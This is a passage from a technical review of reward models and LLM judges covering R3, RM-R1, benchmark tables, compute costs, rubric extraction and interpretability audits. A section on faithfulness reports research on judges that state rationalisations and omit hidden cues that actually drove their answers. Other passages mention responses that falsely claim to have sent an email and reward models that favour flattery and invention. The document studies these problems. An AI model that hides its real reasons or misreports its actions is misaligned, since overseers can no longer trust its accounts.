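*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply the rubric. The model takes a task description, the material to judge and the rubric, and returns an explanation and a score. It can grade a single response from 1 to 5, choose between two responses, or mark a response true or false. Developers can therefore store a grade for each response, which RM-R1's verdicts don't allow, but many responses will tie because there are only five grades.

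R3 learns only by imitation. The team drew 20,000 varied examples from a pool of over a million, and GPT-4o mini wrote rubrics for single-response tasks that lacked one. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then wrote a judgment of every example. The team discarded the judgments with a wrong score, which left about 14,000. They then discarded the examples that a 4-billion-parameter model got right in all five tries without reasoning, which left about 4,000 harder ones. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, on each of these two sets.

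In one training example, a response states that there are 30 prime numbers between 1 and 100. The rubric reserves a score of 1 for answers that are entirely false and have no logical foundation. DeepSeek-R1 gives the response a 1, explaining that the true number is 25 and that the response includes no list. A reader can check the count and compare the explanation with the rubric's wording.

For pairs, however, R3's standard rubric contains no criteria, only definitions of the two labels. "Response 1" means the first response is better, and "Response 2" means the second is. RewardBench and RM-Bench consist of pairs, so R3's scores on these benchmarks don't show how well the model follows a detailed rubric.

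### Strong on maths and code, weaker on RewardBench

The table compares the judges with larger reward models and with general language models that received only a prompt. Chat Hard is a RewardBench category, and the last four columns are the parts of RM-Bench.

| Model | RewardBench | Chat Hard | RM-Bench | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B, black box | 95.1 | 91.0 | 70.9 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 |
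| Nemotron-4 340B, named scores | 92.0 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 84.0 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 47.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 76.1 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 91.8 | 81.8 | 86.2 | 77.6 | 93.0 | 80.8 | 93.4 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 85.2 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 91.4 | 83.1 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
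| RM-R1, 32B, DeepSeek backbone | 90.9 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |
| R3, 4B | 87.5 | 75.7 | 80.6 | 69.3 | 91.0 | 71.4 | 90.5 |
| R3, 14B | 89.3 | 79.8 | 84.9 | 76.5 | 92.4 | 78.7 | 91.9 |

The 14-billion-parameter R3 beats INF-ORM by 27 points on maths and 22 on code. In both, a judge can work out the answer and check the responses against it. R3's lead is only 10 points on chat, and it trails by 3 on safety. On RewardBench it trails by 5.8 points overall and by 11.2 on Chat Hard.

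Judges that reason also seem less easily misled by style. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the wrong response is the longer or better formatted one. INF-ORM gets 44.8% of these right, which is below chance, and R3 gets 77.1%. On the easy pairs, where style favours the right response, the two models score about the same, at 91.8% and 91.4%.

Much of the advantage in maths probably comes from the backbones. RM-R1 gains 11.6 points on maths when it starts from a DeepSeek reasoning model instead of an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. OpenAI's o4-mini, with only a prompt, does better than either family on RM-Bench. Anugraha and colleagues don't report how the Qwen3 models scored before R3 training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to R3's performance.

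Chen and colleagues emphasise that a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 beats much larger models on the average of RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a broader test of helpfulness and harmlessness. It averages 79.6, against 78.8 for INF-ORM and 77.1 for Nemotron-4 340B. Its lead over INF-ORM depends on which RM-Bench score is used for INF-ORM. Chen and colleagues list 70.9, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, list 73.8, which would raise INF-ORM's average to 79.8. The best 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 would still be ahead, at 81.5.

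Smaller judges have often done badly. The better of the two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models averages 73.9 on the same three benchmarks, while Skywork's 2024 black-box model with 8 billion parameters averages 77.5. *Think Twice* reports that reasoning judges overtake other reward models at about 14 billion parameters. R3 scores 80.6 on RM-Bench with only 4 billion, which suggests that the threshold depends on the backbone and has been falling.

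A reward model trained on good preference data can do as well as one that writes out its reasoning. Skywork-Reward-V2, a black-box model built on Qwen3 8B, scores 82.6 on RM-Bench, and R3 with the same backbone scores 82.1. On RewardBench, Skywork leads by 93.7 to 87.5. But Skywork was trained on 26 million preference pairs, compared with 14,000 written judgments for R3.

### One backbone, with and without reasons

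Two teams have tested what written reasoning adds when the backbone and training pairs stay the same. Chen and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter backbone to give only a verdict and compared it with RM-R1. Wu and colleagues trained models that can each answer immediately or reason first.

| Backbone | RewardBench, verdict only | RewardBench, with reasons | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, with reasons |
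|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 89.0 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, all pairs | 90.9 | 91.4 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, 20,000 pairs | 85.9 | 90.5 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, 20,000 pairs | 87.5 | 91.9 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

On these figures, transparency improves accuracy. Written reasons raise the score in every row, and by more on RM-Bench than on RewardBench.

The training still differs in ways that favour the reasoning versions. In the first row, they learned from judgments by Claude and o3, which contain more information than a bare label. In the other rows, the reasoning versions had a round of reinforcement learning that either was not given to the verdict-only versions or did not target quick verdicts. The baselines are also judges that read both responses together, so none of these tests includes an ordinary reward head.

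Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model can also reason only when its quick verdict is uncertain, much as CAMEL does. It then averages 84.3 across three benchmarks, compared with 84.2 when it always reasons, and uses 22.5% fewer tokens.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, tested whether training on the quality of the reasons makes a judge more accurate. Their method, DeCert, uses fixed criteria with fixed weights. For code and science questions, these are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. In simplified form, each criterion counts as +1 if the judgment favours response A on it, −1 if it favours B and 0 for a tie. Suppose a judgment finds A more correct, B more complete and clearer, and the two equal on instructions. The total is

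0.40 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05,

so the verdict should be A, narrowly. A judgment that reports these findings and then picks B contradicts itself. DeCert also uses language models to check whether each claim has support and whether the reasons cover the main differences between the responses.

The team collected eight judgments for each pair and trained 8-billion-parameter judges to prefer the better ones. When all eight had the right verdict, only the quality of their reasons made some better than others. Judges trained this way score 67.0 (Llama) and 76.2 (Qwen3) on RM-Bench, compared with 63.3 and 73.5 for judges trained on the same data by verdict alone. Both kinds of judge write reasons, so the gain comes from grading those reasons. R3 scores higher than either Qwen3 judge with the same backbone, so the results support the training signal more than the finished judges.

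### When a smaller judge costs more

Unlike a score-only model, a judge generates text as well as processing its input. Each input or output token takes roughly two operations per parameter. In R3's 4,000 training examples, the input averages 442 words and the judgment 851 words, or about 590 and 1,135 tokens. We can suppose the input consists of a 50-token question, two 200-token responses and 140 tokens of instructions.

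- The 4-billion-parameter R3 processes 1,725 tokens, which takes 2 × 4 billion × 1,725, or 13.8 trillion operations.
- An 8-billion-parameter model with a reward head reads the question with each response, 500 tokens in all, which takes 2 × 8 billion × 500, or 8 trillion operations.

The small judge is half the size of the 8-billion-parameter score-only model but needs 1.7 times as much computation to compare two responses. The 14-billion-parameter R3 would need 48 trillion operations for the same comparison, as much as a score-only model with 48 billion parameters. To choose the best of 64 such responses, the small judge would need a knockout tournament of 63 comparisons and about 870 trillion operations, while the 8-billion-parameter model would need 256 trillion.

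Longer responses can reverse the order. With 2,000 tokens per response and a judgment of the same length, the small judge takes 43 trillion operations per pair and the score-only model takes 66 trillion.

The difference in waiting time is far larger than the difference in operations, because a judge writes its tokens one after another and the processor must fetch all the model's weights for each one. For the 4-billion-parameter R3, the processor fetches about 8 gigabytes per token and 9,000 gigabytes for the whole judgment, which takes three seconds at 3,000 gigabytes per second. The 8-billion-parameter model would finish in a few hundredths of a second. Judgments run at the same time share each fetch, so a busy system loses less time per judgment.

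Shorter judgments would save money but seem to lower accuracy. The average score of a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 improved as Chen and colleagues raised its token limit from 512 to 8,192.

### Reasons that may not be causes

A judge could reach a verdict for reasons it never states and then write a justification for it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the text alone can't show whether this has happened, because an honest account and a good rationalisation can read the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models used a hidden cue to reach an answer and left it out of their written reasoning. RM-R1's training gives it no particular incentive to state its actual reasons, because its reward depends only on the verdict. In addition, o3 had already been given the answer when it wrote about a quarter of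 the judgments that RM-R1 was trained to imitate.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) measures how often judges reach the right verdict for reasons that people wouldn't give. It splits human annotators' explanations into separate points and counts how many of them a judge's reasons match. In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both prefer the right response. o3 matches three of the annotators' four points, including that the other response breaks the limit and never names the game. o3-mini, which matches none of the points, praises the right response's emoji and a heading that specifies fewer than 100 characters, but it doesn't count the characters.

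Training a judge only on verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of points in human explanations that the judge matched fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human points. The match rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and logical judgments, was 82.9 with this combined reward and 76.8 with verdict-only training. However, the judge trained with the combined reward also learned from human explanations, which were not used to train the verdict-only judge.

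A judgment is more useful to a reader when its stated reasons match human reasons, but a judge model could learn to produce the expected reasons without basing its judgment on them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites evidence that rewarding a model's whole written reasoning can favour fluent rationalisations over honest accounts.

There is better evidence that the writing as a whole affects verdicts. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, with the same weights in both modes, scores 80.2% on RM-Bench when it answers immediately and 88.2% when it reasons first, so writing must change its verdict on at least 8% of the pairs. This doesn't show which sentences mattered, or whether the text influenced the other verdicts. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) links the reasoning more closely to the score. One model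 writes the reasoning, a reward model reads it before scoring, and the writer is rewarded for how well its text helps predict the recorded preferences. The text therefore has to be useful to the scorer, though not necessarily in the way a human reader would expect.

In the first of two tests, Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed too. After DeCert's training, the reasons changed in 88.9% of judgments for the Llama judge, up from 64.5%, and in 93.4% for the Qwen3 judge, up from 87.2%. The reasons therefore usually depend on what the responses contain. The test doesn't show that the verdict depends on the reasons, and Sun and colleagues accept that they haven't established this.

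The second test swapped the order of the responses. The untrained Qwen3 judge changed its preference on 32% of pairs, and the trained one on 19%. Random variation in the text may account for some of these changes, but the order caused the rest, and no sensible rubric lists order as a criterion. Order can't affect a reward model that scores each response separately.

A more direct test would keep the responses the same, edit the written reasons and check whether the verdict changes. For the sickle-cell question, someone could delete the objection to A's accuracy and let RM-R1 continue from there. If it still picked B, the objection probably wasn't necessary for the verdict. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anugraha and colleagues report such a test.

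### OpenAI's search for a rubric

A rubric that describes a whole reward model is easier to check than the reasons for a single verdict, because researchers can count how often the two agree. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, searched for such rubrics at OpenAI. Their method, ARGO, gives a rubric to a fixed judge and compares the judge's preferences with the reward model's. For one pair, let p be the reward model's probability that the first response is better and q the judge's. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

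p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the reward model gives 90% and the judge 60%, the mismatch is 0.23. If the judge gives 85%, it is 0.01. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average mismatch, in a loop of four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each one to the training pairs, and the rubric gets a score for how closely the results match the reward model's.
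3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. A review of what worked and what didn't goes into the writer's next prompt.

The team applied this to two reward models. One was trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other on choices by experts who knew OpenAI's policies. For the first, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement on new pairs. Rubrics that ARGO fitted directly to the users' raw choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out inconsistencies between people. If the team also tested those rubrics against raw choices, noise in the test labels would have lowered their score further.

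Guessing would give 50% agreement, so 76% is about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The rubric and the reward model still disagree on about one pair in four, so the rubric could completely miss a bias that matters in only a tenth of pairs. Sodhi and colleagues also don't report how often the same judge agrees with the reward model without a rubric. If it already agreed 70% of the time, the rubric would add only six percentage points.

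The rubrics are still informative. The one for ordinary users favours concrete output, such as code and lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" remain. It also rewards a confident tone and accepting the user's premise, and penalises caution. A language model trained on these preferences could learn to flatter users and make things up. The experts' rubric favours short, exact answers and penalises responses that falsely claim to have done something, such as sending an email. The prompts and responses also differed between the groups, so taste alone doesn't explain the contrast. A third reward model, for web pages, preferred an attractive page with broken buttons to a plainer one.

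Agreement improved as the experts' rubrics became less explicit. Early versions had caps and overrides, such as a limit on the total score of any response with an invented citation. Later ones used percentage weights, and the final ones mostly let the judge decide how to combine the criteria. The most accurate rubrics therefore leave more of the decision to the judge, which is another opaque model.

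Once the search is over, reading the rubric takes no further computation, and the original reward model can keep scoring at its usual speed. Developers would also like to edit the rubric, for instance by deleting the preference for a confident tone, and train with the edited version. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably such edits would change the trained model's behaviour.

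## Audits: whether the readable parts explain the score

The labels on a transparent reward model's component scores need checking as much as OpenAI's rubrics did. ArmoRM's safety score was trained on safety annotations, but it might measure something that merely accompanies safety in the training data, such as a polite refusal.

Names based on training data can mislead even when they describe a whole model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained only for harmlessness scored higher than those trained only for helpfulness on several tests of helpfulness, including the Focus and Factuality categories of RewardBench 2.

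### Nineteen labels, three datasets

In 2026, an independent researcher posted an informal audit of ArmoRM online. It tested the hypothesis that each of the model's 19 scores measures the quality named in its label. The main test treated each score as a small reward model and counted how often it was higher for the chosen response in a pair. To pass, a score had to be right on at least 65% of the pairs, by a margin too consistent to be chance.

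On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only the score labelled "readability" passed. On RewardBench, 17 scores passed. The safety score there was right on 85% of all pairs and 95% of those with offensive requests, but on only 50% of one set of adversarial LLMBar pairs.

In HelpSteer2, people rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities that ArmoRM also scores. The researcher then used these ratings to build targeted pairs, where one quality differs by at least two points and the other four by at most one.

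| Score | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 60.5 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 57.8 | 95.0 |

The researcher concluded that the labels are meaningful, but that an audit can confirm this only with data that isolates each quality. That seems right for verbosity and probably for complexity, although the complexity figure comes from just 35 pairs. The first column is weak evidence about the labels, because a verbosity score could measure wordiness perfectly and still be "wrong" on most pairs if annotators preferred shorter answers.

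The evidence for the other three labels is weaker. On the 200 pairs that target helpfulness, the safety score was right 71% of the time and the helpfulness score 67%. The gap could be due to chance, but a score that measured only safety shouldn't do so well there. The pairs don't fully isolate helpfulness, though, because the other qualities can differ by a point, probably in the same direction.

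The audit also has some faults that affect its headline counts:

- The HH-RLHF sample is the first 800 pairs of a dataset that keeps its harmlessness and helpfulness pairs in separate folders. If the folders load in alphabetical order, the sample contains only harmlessness pairs. The less harmful reply is often a short refusal, which would explain why helpfulness, complexity and verbosity all fall below 50%. It would not explain why the safety score got only 52%.
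- The researcher counts 18 passes on the ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, but four of the five accuracies in that column are below the 65% threshold.
- Some of the labels aren't ArmoRM's. The model's page on Hugging Face lists all 19, and "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness" are not among them. The researcher may have attached names to the wrong outputs, in which case the "safety" results could belong to some other score. The strong results for complexity and verbosity suggest that at least those two names are in the right place.

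HelpSteer2 is also an easy test for these five scores, because Wang and colleagues trained them on the original HelpSteer, which uses the same qualities and scale.

### Scores that rise and fall together

If the labels described separate qualities, the scores should be able to vary independently. Across 1,600 HH-RLHF responses, the audit found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 between safety and honesty. Of the 171 pairs of scores, 25 had a correlation above 0.7.

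Some correlation between the scores is expected, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful. But the researcher compared the weight vectors that produce the scores and found them nearly orthogonal. Similarity between the vectors accounted for only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores correlate.

For example, suppose the backbone had only two activations, with one score equal to the first and another equal to the second. The scores would use completely different weights, but they would rise and fall together if the backbone nearly always raised both activations at once. The researcher therefore attributes the overlap to the backbone. This explanation is plausible because ArmoRM's backbone had already been trained to produce a single overall preference score, but the researcher did not test it by changing the backbone.

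Another of the audit's tests is circular. The researcher trained classifiers on ArmoRM's activations to predict whether each score was above its median, and the classifiers were right 74% to 92% of the time. But each score is a weighted sum of those same activations, so a classifier should do well whatever the score measures.

### Following the reward through the backbone

To look inside the backbone, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted tools that researchers had built for ordinary language models. Each of the backbone's 32 layers has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Every step adds 4,096 numbers to a running total, and the reward head takes a weighted sum of the final total. Apart from a last rescaling, the reward therefore splits exactly into

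reward = w·e + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·a₃₂ + w·m₃₂ + b,

where w is the head's list of weights, e represents the last token before the first layer, a₁ and m₁ are what the first layer's attention and feed-forward steps add, and b is a constant. Each term is that step's attribution. Applying w to the running total after each layer shows how the reward builds up.

Nadaf ran this on about 695 RewardBench pairs for each of two models, ArmoRM and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that was SARM's closest black-box rival. In Skywork's model, the gap between chosen and rejected responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, the gap reached that point earlier, on average 64% to 78% of the way through, and the location varied much more from pair to pair.

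Nadaf connects ArmoRM's variability to its multiple scores. However, the library needs a single list of weights, so by default it averages ArmoRM's 19 lists. This leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction, so the analysed number is not the reward ArmoRM outputs.

The earlier layers of Skywork's model may contain the information despite the late build-up, because Nadaf's method detects only what already points in the final head's direction. SARM retrains the same kind of backbone, reads it at the middle layer, and is about as accurate as Skywork's model.

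### Where attribution and intervention disagree

Attribution shows what each step adds to the reward. Nadaf tested the effect of changing a step by patching, which means running the model on the chosen response, replacing one step's activations with those from the rejected response, and measuring how far the reward moves. If attribution identified the important steps, its ranking of the 64 steps should agree with the ranking from patching.

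Attribution and patching did not rank the models' components similarly. In Skywork's model, the rank correlation between the two was −0.45 for helpfulness, −0.26 for correctness and −0.07 for safety. In ArmoRM, the correlations were −0.28, 0.13 and 0.08, respectively. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward step had the largest attribution, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward step moved the reward by 30.31.

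Early steps probably matter more under patching because every later layer uses their output, even though they may add little to the reward directly. Nadaf also suggests that late steps are redundant, so that others make up for a missing one. That can't apply to the last step, because nothing comes after it. Patching the last step should change the reward by the difference between what it adds for the two responses, apart from the rescaling. The effect would be near zero if the step added about 5.6 to both, and its high attribution then wouldn't explain why one response won.

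The patching figures also call for caution. A change of 30 is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between chosen and rejected responses on the helpfulness pairs. Swapping an early step's activations across the whole text may put the network in a state that no real response would produce.

This comparison used three pairs per model, one for each quality, rather than the 695 used for the rest. Patching all 64 steps takes about 30 minutes per pair, so the full set would take two weeks per model on one processor. Nadaf acknowledges this limit. Three pairs are enough to show that attribution can mislead, but too few to estimate how often it does.

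Concept names can be misleading here too. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting texts and compared them with the Skywork head. All six pointed towards higher reward, including both confidence (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment) and hedging (0.25), which should be opposites. These two directions probably share something more general that neither name describes. However, a separate test with two pairs suggested that the model penalises confident wording.

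### Whether routing weights explain a verdict

The routing weights in a sparse mixture of experts are the same for both responses in a pair, so they can't explain why one scored higher. Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Routing Weights*, therefore describe each expert using the pairs where its influence, the routing weight times the score gap, is largest. They call this method contribution contrast.

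Suppose an expert with a router weight of 0.9 scores the chosen response 0.1 higher than the rejected one, while another with a weight of 0.1 scores it 3 lower (made-up figures). Their contributions to the score difference are 0.09 and −0.30, so the rejected response scores higher overall because of the expert with the much smaller weight.

The group then checked whether each description predicts which new pairs the expert contributes to (fidelity). They also removed an expert on the pairs where its signal is strongest and counted how often the verdict changed. They did the same with single features for SARM and WIMHF.

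| Method | Fidelity, preference-700K | Fidelity, Reddit | Verdicts changed, preference-700K | Verdicts changed, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| WIMHF | 0.20 | 0.23 | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Sparse mixture, routing weights | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Sparse mixture, contribution contrast | 0.36 | 0.42 | 1.3% | 7.2% |

The contribution-based descriptions have the highest fidelity on both datasets, and five human raters also preferred them. SARM scored only 0.06 on preference-700K, meaning its feature names predicted almost nothing about where the features would be active, but this score comes from the group's own rerun of SARM.

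The last two columns show that, for every method, removing an expert rarely changes the verdict, even where that expert should matter most. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks, because the test is demanding. If three experts contribute 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in favour of the same response, removing the first takes away 60% of the gap, but the response still wins. A better measure would be how much of the gap disappears.

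The removal test also doesn't show that contribution contrast selects more decisive examples. When Wang and colleagues applied all the signals to one trained model, removal changed 8.3% of verdicts on the pairs chosen by routing weight and 7.9% on those chosen by contribution. The advantage on Reddit shown in the table therefore seems to come from how they trained the model. That advantage also depends on the number of experts. With five experts instead of 20, removal changed 26.7% of verdicts in the routing-based model and 6.6% in the contribution-based one.

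Developers can still use the descriptions to spot problems. One expert trained on preference-700K favours "lengthy, conversational elaborations" over concise answers, and another favours broad, tangential exposition over following the instruction. Routing weights would not have revealed either preference. However, three of the 20 experts have identical descriptions, about keeping to a required format. Wang and colleagues accept that their tests can't prove that a description is complete or the only one that fits.

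### Editing the response to test an explanation

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested explanations by changing the text. Their method works on black-box reward models and needs no access to the backbone:

1. The reward model scores two responses to a prompt.
2. A language model, the explainer, proposes short explanations for the gap, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."
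3. Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both edited versions. The explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

The explainer first learns from GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. Then He and colleagues generate explanations for 4,000 more pairs, test them by editing, and train the explainer to prefer those that pass.

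One example uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" The weaker response rambles about cattle having wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger response lowers its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The explanation that the reward model favors direct answers passes this test, but the first edit also supplied a correct answer that the weaker response had never clearly given. The reward model may have responded more to correctness than to directness.

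The table gives success rates for FsfairX, the black-box model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone, on 300 new pairs with three explanations each.

| Source of the explanations | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with a fixed list of qualities | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer, 4B, before training on edits | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
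| RewardExplainer, 4B, after training on edits | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Training on the results of edits clearly helps, and a 4-billion-parameter explainer trained this way does much better than GPT-4o. With two other reward models, 41% and 43% of its explanations passed both tests. More than half still failed, though some of these may never have reached the editing stage. The procedure first discards explanations that don't distinguish the two responses, and the published rates seem to count all 900.

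A pass can also mean very little, because any change in the right direction counts. In one example, adding a behaviour raised the score by 0.30 when the gap between the responses was 3.68. Requiring both the addition and the removal to work does rule out the possibility that rewriting raises the score simply by making a response more polished. If it always did, the addition would pass but the removal, which should lower the score, would fail.

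Unlike ArmoRM's weighted scores, these explanations don't add up to the reward. For a question about how many legs a MacBook has, edits based on three explanations raised the weaker response's score by 1.46, 5.56 and 5.73 when tested one at a time. These increases total about 12.8, but the gap between the two responses' scores was only 6.73. The weaker response said that a MacBook has four legs, and each edit may have raised the score partly by correcting that error.

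### Using the explanations to fix a reward model

He and colleagues also looked for explanations that passed on pairs where the reward model's preferences differed from people's. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, the explanations pointed to six habits, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details back to them. The team added each habit to rejected responses, then retrained the reward model on an equal mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. They trained a control model on the same number of ordinary pairs.

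| Reward model and test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Mistral 7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Mistral 7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

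Both benchmarks test whether superficial features can cause a reward model to make errors. On RewardHackBench, more than half of each older model's gain came from extra training alone. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs account for most of the gain. The Skywork model, which started with the highest scores, hardly changed. Accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests general judgment, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 points for the Mistral model and 0.4 points for the Skywork model.

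### A readable last step on an unreadable network

A critic could argue that ArmoRM, SARM and the sparse mixtures explain only the last step, because they all rely on an opaque backbone. If ArmoRM's safety score drops, the formula shows how much reward the response lost, but not whether danger or merely a rude tone lowered the score. The correlations in the audit strengthen this objection, since the backbone may not distinguish between qualities that have separate names.

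Defenders of readable heads can reply that the last step is where the model trades one quality against another, and that developers often want to control this trade-off. The ArmoRM team could subtract verbosity, and SARM's developers could strengthen a safety feature, because the effect of each change on the reward follows from the formula. Analyzing the backbone doesn't automatically explain more, either. Nadaf's method divides the entire reward among the backbone's steps, but on the tested pairs these shares poorly predicted the effect of changing a step.

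The reply is more convincing about control than about explanation. Doubling the weight on "safety" changes the reward by a known amount, whatever the safety score detects. Developers can test what it detects without examining the model's internals. They could make one edit that only makes a response less safe and another that only changes its tone, then see which edit changes the safety score.

### Built-in parts or explanations afterwards

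If outside tests can explain any reward model, there is less reason to accept lower accuracy for built-in transparency. RewardExplainer finds its explanations using only scores, so it could work even on a model whose weights are secret. Developers with access to the weights can also reduce a model's biases directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with simple probes on a reward model's activations, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2.

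Nadaf's library can even give a black-box model an approximate version of SARM's formula. With a sparse autoencoder trained afterwards, the reward becomes roughly

reward ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + constant,

where f₁ is the first feature's strength and d₁ is its direction. The head's weights stay as they were, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. Nadaf has not yet run this experiment, and the approximation loses whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

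That loss is one reason to build readable parts into the reward model. In SARM, the listed contributions account for the whole reward for every response. After-the-fact explanations cover only what someone thought to propose, and more than half of RewardExplainer's explanations fail its own test. *One Bias After Another* reports that its linear corrections work on simple biases but not on more complex ones.

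The choice also depends on how much accuracy a developer gives up for readability. On SparseRM's three tasks the loss was almost zero, so a developer would gain little by using a black-box model and adding explanations afterwards. The sparse mixture lost much more on LMArena, and there the black-box option looks more attractive. In both cases, a model with readable parts still needs outside tests, because the names given to those parts can be wrong even when the formula that combines them is exact.

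ArmoRM and FsfairX would make a good direct comparison because they share a backbone. Researchers could show people ArmoRM's named scores for some responses and RewardExplainer's sentences about FsfairX for others, then ask them to predict which edits would lower the reward. He et al. did not include ArmoRM among their reward models.

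## Nemotron-Cascade and RewardBench 2: what accuracy predicts about training

In comparisons that held the backbone and training data fixed, readable reward models lost between zero and about four points of pairwise accuracy. Whether that loss matters depends on how the reward model is used. Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model will work for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it helps developers avoid bad reward models but is a poor way to choose among decent ones.

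### Ten times the parameters for three points

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. One training stage needed a reward model, so the team trained several on the same 82,000 preference pairs, all with ordinary reward heads. About 46,000 pairs came from the human-annotated HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 collections. For the rest, a language model rewrote each prompt to be slightly off-topic. The rejected response was a stronger model's answer to the rewritten prompt, and the chosen response was a weaker model's answer to the original.

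| Backbone | RewardBench | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 95.2 | 89.7 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 94.1 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3, 14B, reasoning switched off | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3, 14B, reasoning switched on | 46.4 | 46.3 |

Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters adds 3.2 points. The choice of backbone can matter more than size, since the newer Qwen3 model falls below chance when its reasoning mode is left on. WorldPM, a Qwen2.5 model already trained on 15 million preference pairs, led early in training but finished 1.1 points behind the plain Qwen2.5 model.

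Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade found that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically produced badly aligned language models, but the highest-scoring reward model didn't always produce the best language model. The paper suggests that score gains above 90 may mean little because the benchmark is nearly saturated, and that reinforcement learning adds its own variation.

### Smaller reward models follow style

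The same team trained one 7-billion-parameter language model, AceReason-Nemotron, with reward models of different sizes and measured the results on ArenaHard, in which a judge model grades answers to difficult user requests. ArenaHard can also report a style-controlled score, which is meant to separate the substance of an answer from features such as its length.

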